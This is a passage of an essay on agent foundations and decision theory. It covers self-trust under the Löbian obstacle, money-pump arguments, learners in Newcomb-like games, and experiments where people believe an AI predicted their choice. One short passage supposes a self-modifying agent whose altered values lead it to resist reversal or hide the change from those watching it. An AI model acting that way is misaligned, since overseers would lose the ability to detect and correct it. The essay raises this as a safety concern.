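Paul Christiano, whose work Muehlhauser had praised, replied that Steinhardt seemed to be saying that a problem can't be important if human beings can solve it. Christiano wrote that, whether or not self-prediction is hard, nobody has a formal account of an agent that thinks "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He was optimistic that human reasoning has some natural formal structure, and argued that if it does, there is something interesting here that we don't understand. The aim was to explain how an agent could form justified beliefs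 about itself, whether by proof, by generalizing from experience, or by some other means.

Another participant asked why this mattered, arguing that people predict themselves by rough extrapolation rather than logical inference, and that an AI could do the same. Steinhardt gave a milder answer, agreeing that "humans can do it, so it isn't important" would be a bad argument. His point was that human reasoning looks so far from running into Löb's theorem that the theorem is a strange place to start.

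Christiano's reply doesn't really answer this. It shows that we don't understand human self-trust, but not that proof theory is the right tool for understanding it. Steinhardt's observation, though, doesn't show how to build a machine that trusts itself for good reasons.

Steinhardt's second example held up less well. A reader who worked on program analysis objected that the impossibility results come up all the time. Researchers in that field get around them by designing programming languages in which the hard cases can't occur, and by giving up on analysing every possible program. This is a good workaround, but it works because people choose which programs to write.

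Benja Fallenstein, a researcher who worked on the obstacle, then tried to locate the disagreement with a thought experiment in which a computer runs a complete simulation of Steinhardt's brain. The simulated Steinhardt wants to become superintelligent without losing his values, so that he can save the world. He sets out to modify himself through billions of mostly small changes, using careful human reasoning to decide which are safe. Fallenstein expected him to end up with very different values or stop functioning, unless he thought hard about how confident he needed to be, realized he couldn't reach that confidence, and didn't make the billion changes.

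Suppose a person is wrong about only one change in a million, which would be astonishingly good for a human being. Over a billion changes, he would still make about a thousand mistakes. To have a 99% chance of making none, he would have to keep the risk of error in each change to about one in a hundred billion. Formally verified proof was the only way Fallenstein knew for a human being to reach that level of confidence about most of the changes.

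Steinhardt replied that the agent chooses its own modifications, so it can choose ones that are easy to check. For example, it could divide all possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list every move between groups that might be possible, which would give it a finite diagram that is easy to check. Or the programmer could require every modification to come with a proof that it is safe.

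Fallenstein answered that the institute had started from this last proposal. Steinhardt believed it would work because he believed that a modification with a proof of safety is safe. Steinhardt can reason this way, but the agent needs to do so too, and Löb's theorem prevents it. Checking each design in detail wouldn't be enough either. Suppose the first AI builds a second, and so on up to the millionth. Nobody at the start can understand the millionth design, which comes from a far cleverer machine. People would have to argue that it is safe because its maker builds only safe machines, that this is so because of how that maker's own maker worked, and so on back to the beginning. The first AI isn't clever enough to understand the millionth design either, so it needs the same kind of argument.

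Steinhardt then said his real objection was that the case for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract, that nobody had backed it up with concrete examples, and that all the examples he knew from his own work counted against it. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, because nobody could write down a realistic machine of that kind. Fallenstein also granted that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the obstacle, and that some other kind of reasoning, more like ours than like formal logic, might be safe enough for an agent rewriting itself. But Fallenstein didn't think this very likely, and wondered how anyone would find such reasoning. Steinhardt hoped that talking to Christiano in person would resolve most of the technical points.

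Fallenstein's concession matters for the dissolution claim because it means that people don't, strictly speaking, have the Löbian obstacle. The simulated Steinhardt has a different problem, that small risks add up. We don't need a theorem to see this, and it applies to heuristic agents at least as much as to others.

The problem is less serious if he can catch mistakes after they happen. He might keep a copy of his original self to inspect the results, make the changes reversible, or ask friends to watch him for signs of trouble. These methods don't require one-in-a-hundred-billion confidence in advance. But they would fail for the mistakes that matter most if a change to his values also made him stop wanting to reverse it, or made him good at hiding it from his friends. Proving that a change preserves his values is also difficult, because the proof needs a formal definition of those values.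 If the definition is slightly wrong, even a perfect proof won't show that the change preserves the values he actually has.

The part of Fallenstein's argument that survives is that people change themselves very little. Nobody has made a billion deliberate changes to their own brain. A reader of *seeking collaborators*, a call for help with tiling research, suggested that theorists might simplify the problem by assuming a "fixed meta level", meaning that part of the learning algorithm stays the same while the AI it produces can become very powerful. People are in roughly this position. They can learn Portuguese or lose their faith, but they can't rewrite their brain's basic ways of learning, so when they succeed at trusting themselves, they are solving an easier version of the problem.

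### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem now gets less attention than Christiano's question of how an agent could have justified confidence in itself without proving anything. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define trust in terms of modification: an earlier self trusts a later self if it would not prefer to modify the later self when given the opportunity.

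Ordinary maximizers can fail this test. Suppose that Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying just loses you $10, and the usual decision theories recommend refusing. So before the toss, an agent that follows them would want to change what it will later do after heads. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays the $10.

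Demski and his co-authors prove several theorems about agents like this. The easiest concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy, meaning its response to every possible situation, in one very large calculation. If the agent's rewards depend only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because its policy could already have included anything a modified self would do. Demski and his co-authors understandably find this unsatisfying, since the earlier self has already made every decision and never has to trust a later one.

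Their more interesting theorem is about an agent that decides one situation at a time, without knowing in detail what it will do in the others. Such an agent can get stuck. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, red is the better choice now. The theorem assumes that nothing like this happens. It also assumes that the agent knows what rule it decides by, and that each modification changes only a single response. Finally, it assumes that the agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best available one, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

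People meet these conditions poorly. They don't know what rule they decide by, and other people reward and punish them for how they think. They also get stuck in bad choices because of what they expect themselves to do. Somebody who is sure she will break her diet tomorrow, for example, has little reason to refuse cake today.

The chess condition is more awkward. Demski and colleagues note that an agent could perhaps also meet it by *overestimating* its later choices, since an agent that thought far too highly of its future self would see no reason to change anything. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent will leave itself alone, but an agent can do that out of foolishness. Experiments are needed to find out whether people's confidence in their later selves is accurate.

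Demski has since moved closer to realistic agents. According to *understanding trust project update*, a follow-up paper drops the assumption that modifications always work as planned, and lets every action carry some risk of disrupting the agent's own thinking. That is surely closer to the situation of humans, who can't directly rewire their minds but can disrupt their thinking by drinking. *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, describes his current project on when one learner with limited computing power should come to trust another. One learner represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other the progress of AI.

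Both learners are logical inductors, which were introduced in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones it hasn't had time to work out, and keeps revising them. In the long run, it comes to trust its later self, in the sense that if it learns its later self will give an event a probability of 70%, it moves to about 70% now. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a formal answer to Christiano. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, and Demski and colleagues point out that such a reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything. A human may not live long enough for the guarantee to apply.

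*What comes with cheap math?* reports on a project of this kind in which an AI model wrote much of the mathematics and checked it in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The work still required judgement, because there were several times large gaps between what the text claimed and what the computer had verified, and Lean can't check whether a correct theorem is about a good model of the world. The project's formal model two-boxes in Newcomb's problem and leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, so it does not yet include some of what makes self-trust difficult for people.

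### Money pumps

A logical inductor counts as rational because no bettor with limited computing power can keep taking money from it forever. This is a weaker version of an older idea, that an agent is irrational if somebody can take its money for certain. Many people in AI safety have used the older idea to argue that any sufficiently capable agent will become an expected-utility maximizer. If so, human beings are only a stage on the way to that, and how they cope with the problems of agent foundations tells us little about more capable agents.

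Suppose a woman prefers a lamp to a rug, the rug to a clock, and the clock to the lamp, in each case by more than a dollar. She owns the clock. A dealer who charges a dollar a swap can trade her the rug for the clock, then the lamp for the rug, then the clock for the lamp, leaving her with the clock she started with and $3 poorer.

This works only if she doesn't look ahead. If she knows the three offers are coming, she can see that once she has the lamp, she will pay to swap it for the clock. Accepting the lamp therefore means ending up with the clock and $3 poorer. She prefers the rug to that, so she buys the rug for a dollar and stops.

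A more careful dealer can still catch her. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a scheme of this type in the book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). This time she starts with the lamp. The dealer says that for a dollar he will go away. If she won't pay, he will offer to swap the lamp for the rug, free of charge, and if she refuses that, he will offer to swap it for the clock, also free. She reasons backwards:

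- At the last offer she would take the clock, because she prefers it to the lamp.
- So at the offer before it, she is really choosing between the rug and the clock, and she would take the rug.
- So right now she is choosing between the rug and the lamp minus a dollar. She prefers the lamp by more than a dollar, and she pays.

She has paid a dollar to keep a lamp that she could have kept for nothing by saying no three times.

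Even this argument needs the assumption that, at every step, she considers only what lies ahead and expects her later self to do the same. If she could decide at the start to refuse everything, and rely on herself to stick to that decision, she would keep both the lamp and the dollar. So an agent who trusts herself enough to stick to a plan can have circular preferences without losing anything to this dealer. Some philosophers think it is irrational to stick to a plan one no longer prefers, but that is a further claim about rationality, which her losses to the dealer don't prove.

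Even if we accept the argument, it rules out only circular preferences. To derive expected utility, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also requires that the agent can compare any two options (completeness), that its preferences satisfy the independence condition that Allais's choices violate, and that no outcome is infinitely better than another (continuity). Each of these conditions needs its own argument.

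Completeness may be the weakest point, as Elliott Thornley argued in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). Suppose a man can't rank a job as a lawyer against a job as a cellist. He isn't indifferent between them, since an extra $1,000 a year for the law job wouldn't make him prefer it. He starts with the law job, swaps it for the cellist job, and then swaps that for the same law job at $1,000 less a year. Each swap is acceptable to him, but he ends up with a plainly worse job than the one he started with.

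Thornley answers that the man can avoid this kind of loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one he has already turned down. Having given up the better-paid law job, he won't take the worse one. To follow this rule, he only needs to remember what he has turned down. The rule never makes him act against a preference, because it only guides him between options he doesn't rank. But he still isn't an expected-utility maximizer, because he has no single scale on which to place law and music.

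People who violate the independence condition can also be money-pumped. Suppose someone who makes Allais's choices has an 11% chance of winning $1 million, and pays a dollar to swap it for a 10% chance of $5 million, which she prefers. The draw takes place in two stages. She has an 11% chance of getting through the first, and then a 10 in 11 chance of winning the $5 million, so her overall chance is still 10%. If she gets through the first stage, the dealer offers her a certain $1 million in place of her gamble for another dollar. She accepts because certainty appeals to her, as it did in Allais's first problem. She now has what her original ticket would have given her, minus two dollars. If she goes out at the first stage, she has lost one dollar for nothing.

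She too can escape, either by sticking to her original plan or by foreseeing what she will do later and keeping her first ticket. A defender of expected utility who wants to rule out these escapes has to assume again that rational agents look only at what lies ahead, and then find a more elaborate scheme for agents who can foresee their own choices.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales examines the argument that we should expect advanced AI to act as if it maximized expected utility. Its premises are that an agent must act this way to avoid exploitation and that we should expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation. Bales concludes that the argument fails, but he thinks that working out why helps us model advanced AI.

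People meet some of the conditions for being money-pumped. Many can't rank some of their options, and some have circular preferences. But they also remember what they turned down, make plans, and walk away from people who keep offering them the same trade. Whether real people lose money in this way is an empirical question. No theorem rules out a capable agent that isn't an expected-utility maximizer, so the dissolution claim is right on that point, but its defenders would still have to show that the problems go away for such an agent.

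### Learners with no decision theory

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem that bears directly on this question for Newcomb-like problems. It concerns machines that learn by trial and error in a world that responds to their habits. These machines have no theory of rational choice and may have no model of a predictor. Each one keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another to see what happens.

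Put such a learner in front of Newcomb's two boxes again and again. Suppose that the predictor knows how often the learner takes only the closed box, but can't foresee which choice it will make on a particular occasion. If the learner one-boxes 99% of the time, the predictor fills the closed box 99% of the time. The average payoffs are then:

| How often the learner one-boxes | When it takes only the closed box | When it takes both boxes | Overall |
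|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 | $990,010 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 | $10,990 |

The last column shows that the best habit is to one-box as often as possible. But in every row, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one. A learner that has settled into one-boxing but occasionally tries taking both boxes will eventually discover this.

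Bell and colleagues proved a general version. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it selects is the best one available, given that the agent has that policy. If a learner of this type settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, a world that responds smoothly to small changes in the learner's habits, and a learner that never entirely stops experimenting but relies more and more on its estimates. In the game above, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy, so the learner cannot settle on one-boxing, even though one-boxing would make it nearly a million dollars richer each time.

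A learner may never settle on a policy. If it drifts into two-boxing, it will soon find the closed box empty, but its estimate for one-boxing may still date from when the box was full. It may therefore return to one-boxing, find that taking both boxes pays a little more, and start again. In other games, the only ratifiable policy is a random mixture. In one old story, Death predicts whether a man will flee to Damascus or Aleppo and waits for him there. If the man always goes to one city, he would be better off in the other, so his only ratifiable policy is to toss a coin. Bell and colleagues proved that a ratifiable policy always exists under their assumptions, but that in some environments a learner normally can't converge to one and so keeps changing its policy forever.

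This counts against the strong form of the dissolution claim. A machine can lose at Newcomb's problem just by repeating what has worked, without calculating expected utilities from any theory. It loses because it compares actions one at a time while other people respond to its habit, and an agent with vague and shifting goals can do that too. A defender of the claim could fairly object that the machine is not a heuristic agent in the full sense, since its rewards all lie on one fixed scale, but the scale contributes little to the loss.

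What a learner ends up choosing depends heavily on what the predictor can see. If the predictor could foresee each particular choice, one-boxing would always bring a million dollars and two-boxing a thousand, and even the simplest learner would settle on one box. Human life has cases like this, and also cases where other people can see only someone's general tendency. A shopkeeper who is honest 99% of the time has a good reputation, and on the rare day that he cheats a customer who doesn't notice, he makes a little extra. If he learned only from his takings, he would learn to cheat more, and his reputation would worsen. If his face gave him away each time, he would learn to be honest.

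People only partly meet the theorem's assumptions. They repeat what has worked, but they don't face the same choice thousands of times or experiment forever. A shopkeeper can also understand *why* customers come to him, which the learner in the theorem never does, and decide not to test how much cheating would earn him. He can then avoid the theorem's result without having the right decision theory, as long as he sees that his customers are responding to his habits and forgoes the extra money he could make when nobody is watching.

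## Experiments in which people are told their choice was predicted

One-boxing can pay even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. Let S be the sure sum in the open box and L the larger sum that the closed box may hold, and suppose that the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice a person makes. One-boxers find the closed box full whenever the predictor is right, so they get pL on average. Two-boxers find it full only when the predictor is wrong, so they get S + (1 − p)L on average. One-boxers earn more when

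pL > S + (1 − p)L, which simplifies to p > 1/2 + S/(2L).

With the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, one-boxers earn more on average than two-boxers if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. With $1 and $3, the sums in a large experiment from 2026, it has to be right more than about 67% of the time. Two-boxers accept this arithmetic but deny that it gives anyone a reason to leave the sure sum.

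The formula assumes that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. If 70% of people one-box, a predictor that always predicts one-boxing is right 70% of the time, but every closed box is full and two-boxers always leave with more. One-boxing earns more on average only if one-boxers' chance of finding the closed box full exceeds two-boxers' chance by more than S/L. That threshold is a tenth of a percentage point with the usual sums and 33 percentage points with $1 and $3.

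### Imaginary millions

In 1974, after Martin Gardner had discussed the puzzle in *Scientific American*, the magazine invited readers to say what they would do. According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, which reviews the early research, 652 people wrote in and 483 (74%) chose one box. They were not a random sample, and they had just read an argument for each side. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants chose one box. But some of the 17 may have thought that their choice could change the prediction after it was made. If it could, everyone would agree that they should take one box.

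In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky replaced the mysterious predictor in Newcomb's problem with a fictitious computer program, said to base its predictions on a database. Of their 40 participants, 26 still took one box. Shafir and Tversky called this quasi-magical thinking, meaning that people act as if they could influence the outcome without believing they can.

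*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* adds two studies, both with imaginary money. Participants imagined being on a game show whose host offers them $1,000. A machine has predicted whether they will take it, and if it predicted that they would refuse, $1 million is already in their bank account. The machine has made two million predictions and has never been wrong. Refusing the $1,000 is equivalent to one-boxing.

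In the first study, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, but in the second only 31 of 92 did. The researchers had made three changes that look minor. They added a sentence saying that the machine collects its information before the contestant arrives, recruited from a different website, and asked four questions instead of two to check that people understood the rules.

The paper attributes most of the effect to the questions. The first study's two questions covered only cases in which the machine is right. The second study's questions also covered cases in which it is wrong, which may have reminded people that the million is either in the account or not, whatever they do now. This is plausible, since Shafir and Tversky had also explained where the predictions came from and still found a majority for one box. But the extra questions might have pushed people too far the other way, by making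 them imagine mistakes from a machine that never makes any. It is hard to say which version is neutral. Each study also excluded about 71% of its participants for failing checks, so the results describe unusually careful readers.

The same studies tested whether ordinary two-boxers think like philosophers who two-box. Those philosophers mostly follow causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it brings about. They distinguish what they would choose from what they would like to learn they had chosen. A two-boxer who had forgotten her choice should hope to learn that she had refused the $1,000, because that would mean she was almost certainly a millionaire. In the second study, 56 of the 61 people who took the $1,000 said they would rather learn that they had taken it. Either they had not thought this through, or they did not believe the machine could predict their choices.

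### A predictor that watched the mouse

In *Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015) used something closer to a real predictor. They recorded people's mouse movements while they read about the task and while they chose, and used these to predict 73% of the choices before people made them. They also thought the movements showed people's indecision between the two options.

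A predictor with this accuracy would be good enough for either pair of sums, provided that it was equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. With $1 and $3, one-boxers would make $2.19 on average and two-boxers $1.81. But we can't tell from overall accuracy alone whether it was equally accurate for both groups. If 73% of people made the same choice, a predictor that always guessed that choice would have the same overall accuracy without using any mouse data.

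### Cheating on a medical test

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, gave people a similar choice without any boxes. They asked 38 students to keep a forearm in cold water for as long as they could stand it. According to *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010), the experimenters then told the students that people are born with one of two kinds of heart, that one kind means a shorter life, and that exercise changes tolerance for cold differently in each. Some students heard that a healthy heart goes with greater tolerance after exercise, and others heard the opposite. They then spent a minute on an exercise bike and put their arm back in the water. Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told meant a healthy heart.

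Holding out in cold water doesn't change the kind of heart a person was born with, just as leaving the $1,000 doesn't put a million in the other box. A one-boxer can know why she is one-boxing, because a good predictor will have foreseen her reasons too, but the water test is informative only if the person isn't trying to influence it. The students seem to have understood this. According to the Stanford University News Service, most denied having tried to change their result, and the few who admitted it had less confidence in the diagnosis.

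Later experiments also suggest that people need some ambiguity to fool themselves. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010) reports four experiments in which people tracked dots on a screen after learning that speed was a sign of high or low intelligence. They produced flattering results when the feedback was in vague words, but not when it was in exact numbers. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed how much pain they tolerated when they thought their tolerance would reveal how good their skin would be in future, while their reports of how hard they had tried changed in the opposite direction.

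Quattrone and Tversky believed that many of the students both knew and did not know that they were cheating. The philosopher Alfred Mele disagreed. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, argued that the wish for a healthy heart could have moved the students to hold out longer, or give up sooner, without their believing at any level that they were doing it on purpose. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec replied that something in the student must still register the difference between the natural result and the fake one, or it could not produce the fake. In their model, one part of the mind chooses acts and another draws conclusions from them. The value of an act is

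ordinary value + λ × (how pleasant it is to believe what the act reveals),

where λ is the weight that a person gives to good news about themselves. On this account the students need not have been confused about causes. Holding out really did bring them something, a few minutes of feeling healthy. This explanation works less well for Newcomb's problem, where people are after the money and soon find out whether they got it.

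Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment involved less self-deception. They gave 315 students one of two theories about which voters decide the margin in an election. Only one theory allowed a student to imagine that by voting, they could induce like-minded people to vote too. A single vote has the same effect under both theories, but more students said that they would vote under that one. (Tversky and Quattrone also compared their participants to Calvinists, who believed that God had already chosen whom to save and did good works as a sign of having been chosen. They suggested that a Calvinist might try harder than a Catholic, because one sin would be proof enough of damnation, and a Catholic can always go to confession.)

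### One dollar and an AI that predicts nothing

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, ran the largest of these experiments, four online studies with 1,305 people, using small amounts of real money. In three of the studies, participants could take only Box B or take both boxes. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Naito and Shirado told some participants that an AI had already predicted their choice and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take only Box B. They did not tell participants how accurate the AI was.

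No AI actually predicted anything. The program in the first study filled Box B for everyone in the AI group, as if they would all one-box, so one-boxers left with $3 and two-boxers with $4. The supposed predictor was a picture of a robot whose eyes followed the cursor. A comparison group saw a spinning wheel instead and was told that it filled the box at random.

In the second study, some participants first chatted with GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI. It asked about the last expensive thing they had bought, whether they believed in luck, and whether they would risk their purchase on a coin flip. Its instructions were to make them feel understood and to end by telling them that it knew what they would do next, without saying what that was. The third study used imaginary everyday situations.

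| Study | What participants believed about the prediction | One-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| First (200 people) | None, a wheel filled the box at random | 26% |
| | An AI made it | 41% |
| Second (601 people) | None, the box was filled at random | 15% |
| | An AI made it | 45% |
| | An AI made it after chatting with them | 42% |
| Third (303 people, everyday situations) | None | 11% |
| | An AI made it | 27% |
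| | A human expert made it | 37% |

Some people gave up the dollar even when they knew that chance had filled the box, which no decision theory recommends. *Avoiding greedy behavior in situations of uncertainty* (Arad, 2014) found something similar without a predictor. Each of 49 people chose a prize between £16 and £23, wrote it on a sticker, stuck it to one face of a die and rolled. They won the prize if the sticker came up. The chance of winning was the same for every amount, but 31% asked for less than £23. Arad suspected that they were afraid of tempting fate by being greedy. In a second experiment, choosing less than the maximum was correlated with believing that one shouldn't tempt fate.

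The AI itself accounts for only part of the one-boxing in Naito and Shirado's studies. It raised the one-boxing rate by 15 percentage points in the first study and by 27 to 30 in the second.

One-boxing cost each person who did it $1, because the contents of Box B did not depend on the choice. About 43% of the people in the AI groups of the first two studies one-boxed, so the average loss was 43 cents. Naito and Shirado give the loss as between 10.7% and 42.9% of earnings. The lower figure is the loss as a share of the $4 that a two-boxer gets if Box B is always full, and the higher figure is its share of the $1 that she gets if the box is always empty.

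The predictions did not track what people chose, so one-boxing gained them nothing, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who thought the AI was 90% accurate would expect $2.70 from one box and $1.30 from both. Under evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it, she should one-box. So the one-boxers were not necessarily irrational. But each of them lost a dollar, which shows that a predictor with no predictive ability can cost people money if they believe in it.

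Most participants thought the AI was far less than 90% accurate, though. The average estimate in the second study was about 62%, and one-boxing has the higher expected payoff only above 67%. At 62%, taking one box is worth $1.86 on average and taking both is worth $2.14. Some people gave above-average estimates, but one-boxers' estimates were not reliably higher than two-boxers'.

Participants also estimated only how often the AI would predict the choice they had just made, and not how often it would have made the same prediction if they had chosen differently. A one-boxer who thought the AI predicted one-boxing for 62% of people, whatever they were going to do, would also have answered 62%. But she would believe that her choice makes no difference to her chance of finding the box full, so she should take both boxes.

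### Five rounds with the same predictor

In the fourth study, 201 people played five times and saw the result after each round. For half of them, the AI was again a lazy predictor, but it always predicted two-boxing instead of one-boxing, so Box B was always empty. The share of this group who one-boxed fell from about half in the first round to 31% in the last. This raised the AI's apparent accuracy from 48.5% to 69.3%, although its prediction never changed. Its final accuracy was above the 67% threshold, but one-boxers still got nothing.

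Even after finding the box empty four times in a row, 31% were still taking only that box, about twice the rate among people in the second study who believed that chance had filled it. Naito and Shirado see this as a sign that belief in the AI can survive repeated failure. Some people may also have thought the AI would eventually learn that they were one-boxing and reward them, which would be reasonable if the predictor could learn.

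For the other half, the AI always predicted one-boxing, and the share who took one box stayed about the same. A one-boxer in this group always got $3 and always saw the AI predict correctly. She could only discover that she could have had $4 by trying both boxes. The simple learning machines in Bell and Linsefors's theorem would have tried both boxes, because they never entirely stop trying other options.

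### A job, a coupon and a freelance task

Each participant in the third study read three stories, one with a prediction by an AI, one with a prediction by human experts and one with no prediction. Participants earned the same whatever they answered.

**The job interview.** Two equally attractive companies have invited you to interview. You have already interviewed with the first, which makes offers only to candidates it predicts will not interview elsewhere. Its decision is final, but you will not hear it for two weeks. Do you accept the interview with the second company?

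**The data coupon.** Last week your phone company assigned a cheaper plan to customers it predicted would use little data. The assignments are final, but you don't know whether you got the cheaper plan. Today the company offers you 5 gigabytes of free data. Do you take it?

**The freelance task.** A website offers a low-paid task that you are sure to get if you apply, and a well-paid one that you may not get. It has already given priority for the well-paid task to people it predicted would apply only for that task. Do you apply for both?

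These stories are more familiar than a demon with boxes, but they are also messier. A candidate could have ordinary reasons to turn down the other interview, since she may doubt that any hiring decision is final or worry that the first company will hear about it. The phone company bases its prediction on past use, which the customer already knows. If she has always used a lot of data, refusing the coupon is not much evidence that the company predicted otherwise, so even an evidential decision theorist could accept the coupon. The freelance task is the closest of the three to Newcomb's problem.

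### What philosophers and internet forums say

Philosophers favor one-boxing much less than most other groups do. The 2020 survey of philosophers found 31% support for one-boxing and, according to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, about 40% for two-boxing. The LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* compares an earlier survey of philosophers with the site's own 2012 survey. The table's last column leaves out people who did not choose a side.

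| Group | One box | Two boxes | One box, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 74% | 26% | 74% |
| Philosophy undergraduates | 18% | 16% | 53% |
| Philosophy faculty | 21% | 31% | 40% |
| Specialists in decision theory (31 people) | 26% | 61% | 30% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 31% | 40% | 44% |
| LessWrong users, 2012 | 61% | 7% | 90% |

The specialists' answers may not be a reliable guide, even though they have thought about the problem longest. Their training may have shown them that the argument for two-boxing is better, but people who find that argument convincing may also be likelier to go into decision theory, and the survey included only 31 specialists. The LessWrong results have the same problem in the other direction. As the post points out, almost everything on the site about decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it, and users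 may have been under social pressure to agree. The post also suggests that people who think about programs that can read each other's code will find one-boxing more natural.

The size of the sums seems to matter as well. One reader said that they would one-box because they were not going to risk a million dollars for an extra thousand over a problem that bored them. Another reader asked what they would do if the closed box held only $1,500 and the predictor had been right 999 times out of 1,000. The first reader said they would take both, then changed their mind. (The formula puts the threshold for these sums at about 83%, so one-boxers would still come out well ahead.)

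### A theory, a mistake or a habit

Naito and Shirado believe that evidential reasoning explains much of what they found. They suggest that people first form an idea of what they will do, assume that the AI has foreseen it, and then stick to it. They call this "predictive binding". Among the models they fitted to the choices in their second study, an evidential model fit better than a causal one, and a mixture of the two fit slightly better still.

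One participant's explanation fits this account well. They said they would normally take the guaranteed reward, but had realized they needed to suppress their desire for security and commit to Box B. Still, the statistical evidence is thin. The researchers only inferred how strongly participants felt bound to do what they had expected to do, using the choices that this feeling was supposed to explain. The data also left about a one in six chance that the AI had not strengthened the feeling at all.

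There is better evidence that many people were mistaken about causes. One participant in the freelance story wrote that "the AI will screen me out if I try to apply to both", despite having been told that the decision had already been made. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* suggests that people use a rule of thumb, treating one thing as the cause of another if the two nearly always go together. This would explain why a few extra questions about the rules could turn a large majority for one box into a majority for two.

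Uncertainty about causes may also make one-boxing reasonable. The philosopher Dilip Ninan has argued that anyone facing Newcomb's problem should allow at least a small chance that their choice affects what is in the box. With the usual sums, causal decision theory recommends one-boxing if that chance is just over 0.1%, since 0.1% of a million dollars is $1,000. With the AI experiment's sums of $1 and $3, the chance would have to be more than one in three, so a slight doubt can't justify one-boxing by the 43% of people who chose it there.

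Ninan also argued that people do not really have evidential intuitions, because they lose them in medical versions of the problem. The cold-water experiment is some evidence against this, because most of the students acted to get good medical news. But most of them denied doing so, so Ninan may be right about what people are willing to defend.

Some participants misunderstood the game. Naito and Shirado quote six one-boxers' explanations, and in three of them the person expected the AI to predict two-boxing and took one box to outwit it. If the AI had predicted two-boxing, Box B would have been empty, and outwitting it would have earned them nothing. One-boxing was also more common among people who liked taking risks, which suggests that some one-boxers saw it as a gamble on the bigger prize.

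Another possibility is that people were following a social habit where it does not apply. In ordinary life, someone who is judging your character can usually change their mind, and people who grab everything on offer get a bad name, so it is often wise to hold back even when told that the decision is final. The stronger effect of human experts in the everyday stories fits this idea. But if it were right, the chat in the second study should have increased one-boxing, because GPT-4.1 wrote as if it understood the participant, and the chat made no difference.

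The evidence seems to favour a mixture of explanations, with mistakes about causes playing the largest part. There is little sign that most one-boxers or most two-boxers are following a theory. Several two-boxers in the AI experiment said that they wanted to be sure of getting at least a dollar, or that they had ignored the prediction. This is a difficulty for the dissolution claim, because people without a theory still face the problem, and their choices depend on the wording of the question.

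A dollar is also so little that people might give it up out of curiosity, or to see whether the AI really knows. They might think harder about $1,000, and the experiments on Allais's choices found that answers about imaginary millions can differ greatly from choices about small real prizes. We also can't infer how many people would one-box for a million from the 43% who did so for $3. The sure dollar was a third of the $3 prize, while $1,000 is a thousandth of a million. This should make one-boxing more attractive, but the amount at risk is also much larger.

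The invented predictors limit these experiments more than the small stakes do. When the box's contents don't depend on the person, one-boxers lose by design, and the experiment can't show whether people's habits would serve them well with a working predictor. To find out, researchers would have to fill the boxes using real predictions and compare what one-boxers and two-boxers took home. The predictor would need data about the participants, perhaps from their mouse movements or faces.

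## Whether people can read each other's intentions

Outside the laboratory, the most likely working predictors are other people. In *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (2014), Nate Soares argues that people put each other in Newcomb-like situations all the time:

1. We give away information about how we will decide, through our faces, posture, tone of voice and habits, and we can't fully control this.
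2. Other people use the information to decide how to treat us, often before we have made our own choice.
3. If we had been going to choose differently, we would have given away something different.
4. So we are often in the position of somebody facing Newcomb's boxes, with a less reliable predictor.

When Soares worked at Google and needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, he pitched it to each of them differently, according to what he thought each would like. He was predicting their decisions and acting on the predictions.

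Soares doesn't think people do badly in these situations. Often the prediction hardly affects what they get, or they don't notice that they had a choice. The team leads, for example, probably never wondered what pitch a different sort of team lead would have heard. When the prediction does matter, people's reputations help them, and so does caring about honour, fairness and being nice. But Soares knows at least two people who can't keep a job and blame bad luck. Each time they let somebody down, both believe they are taking the best option available, but neither can hide being unreliable.

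### The job interview

Soares works through the example of a candidate for a job worth $100,000. The interviewer forms an impression from the candidate's manner, and the candidate then acts boldly or timidly.

| | Seemed confident at first | Seemed shy at first |
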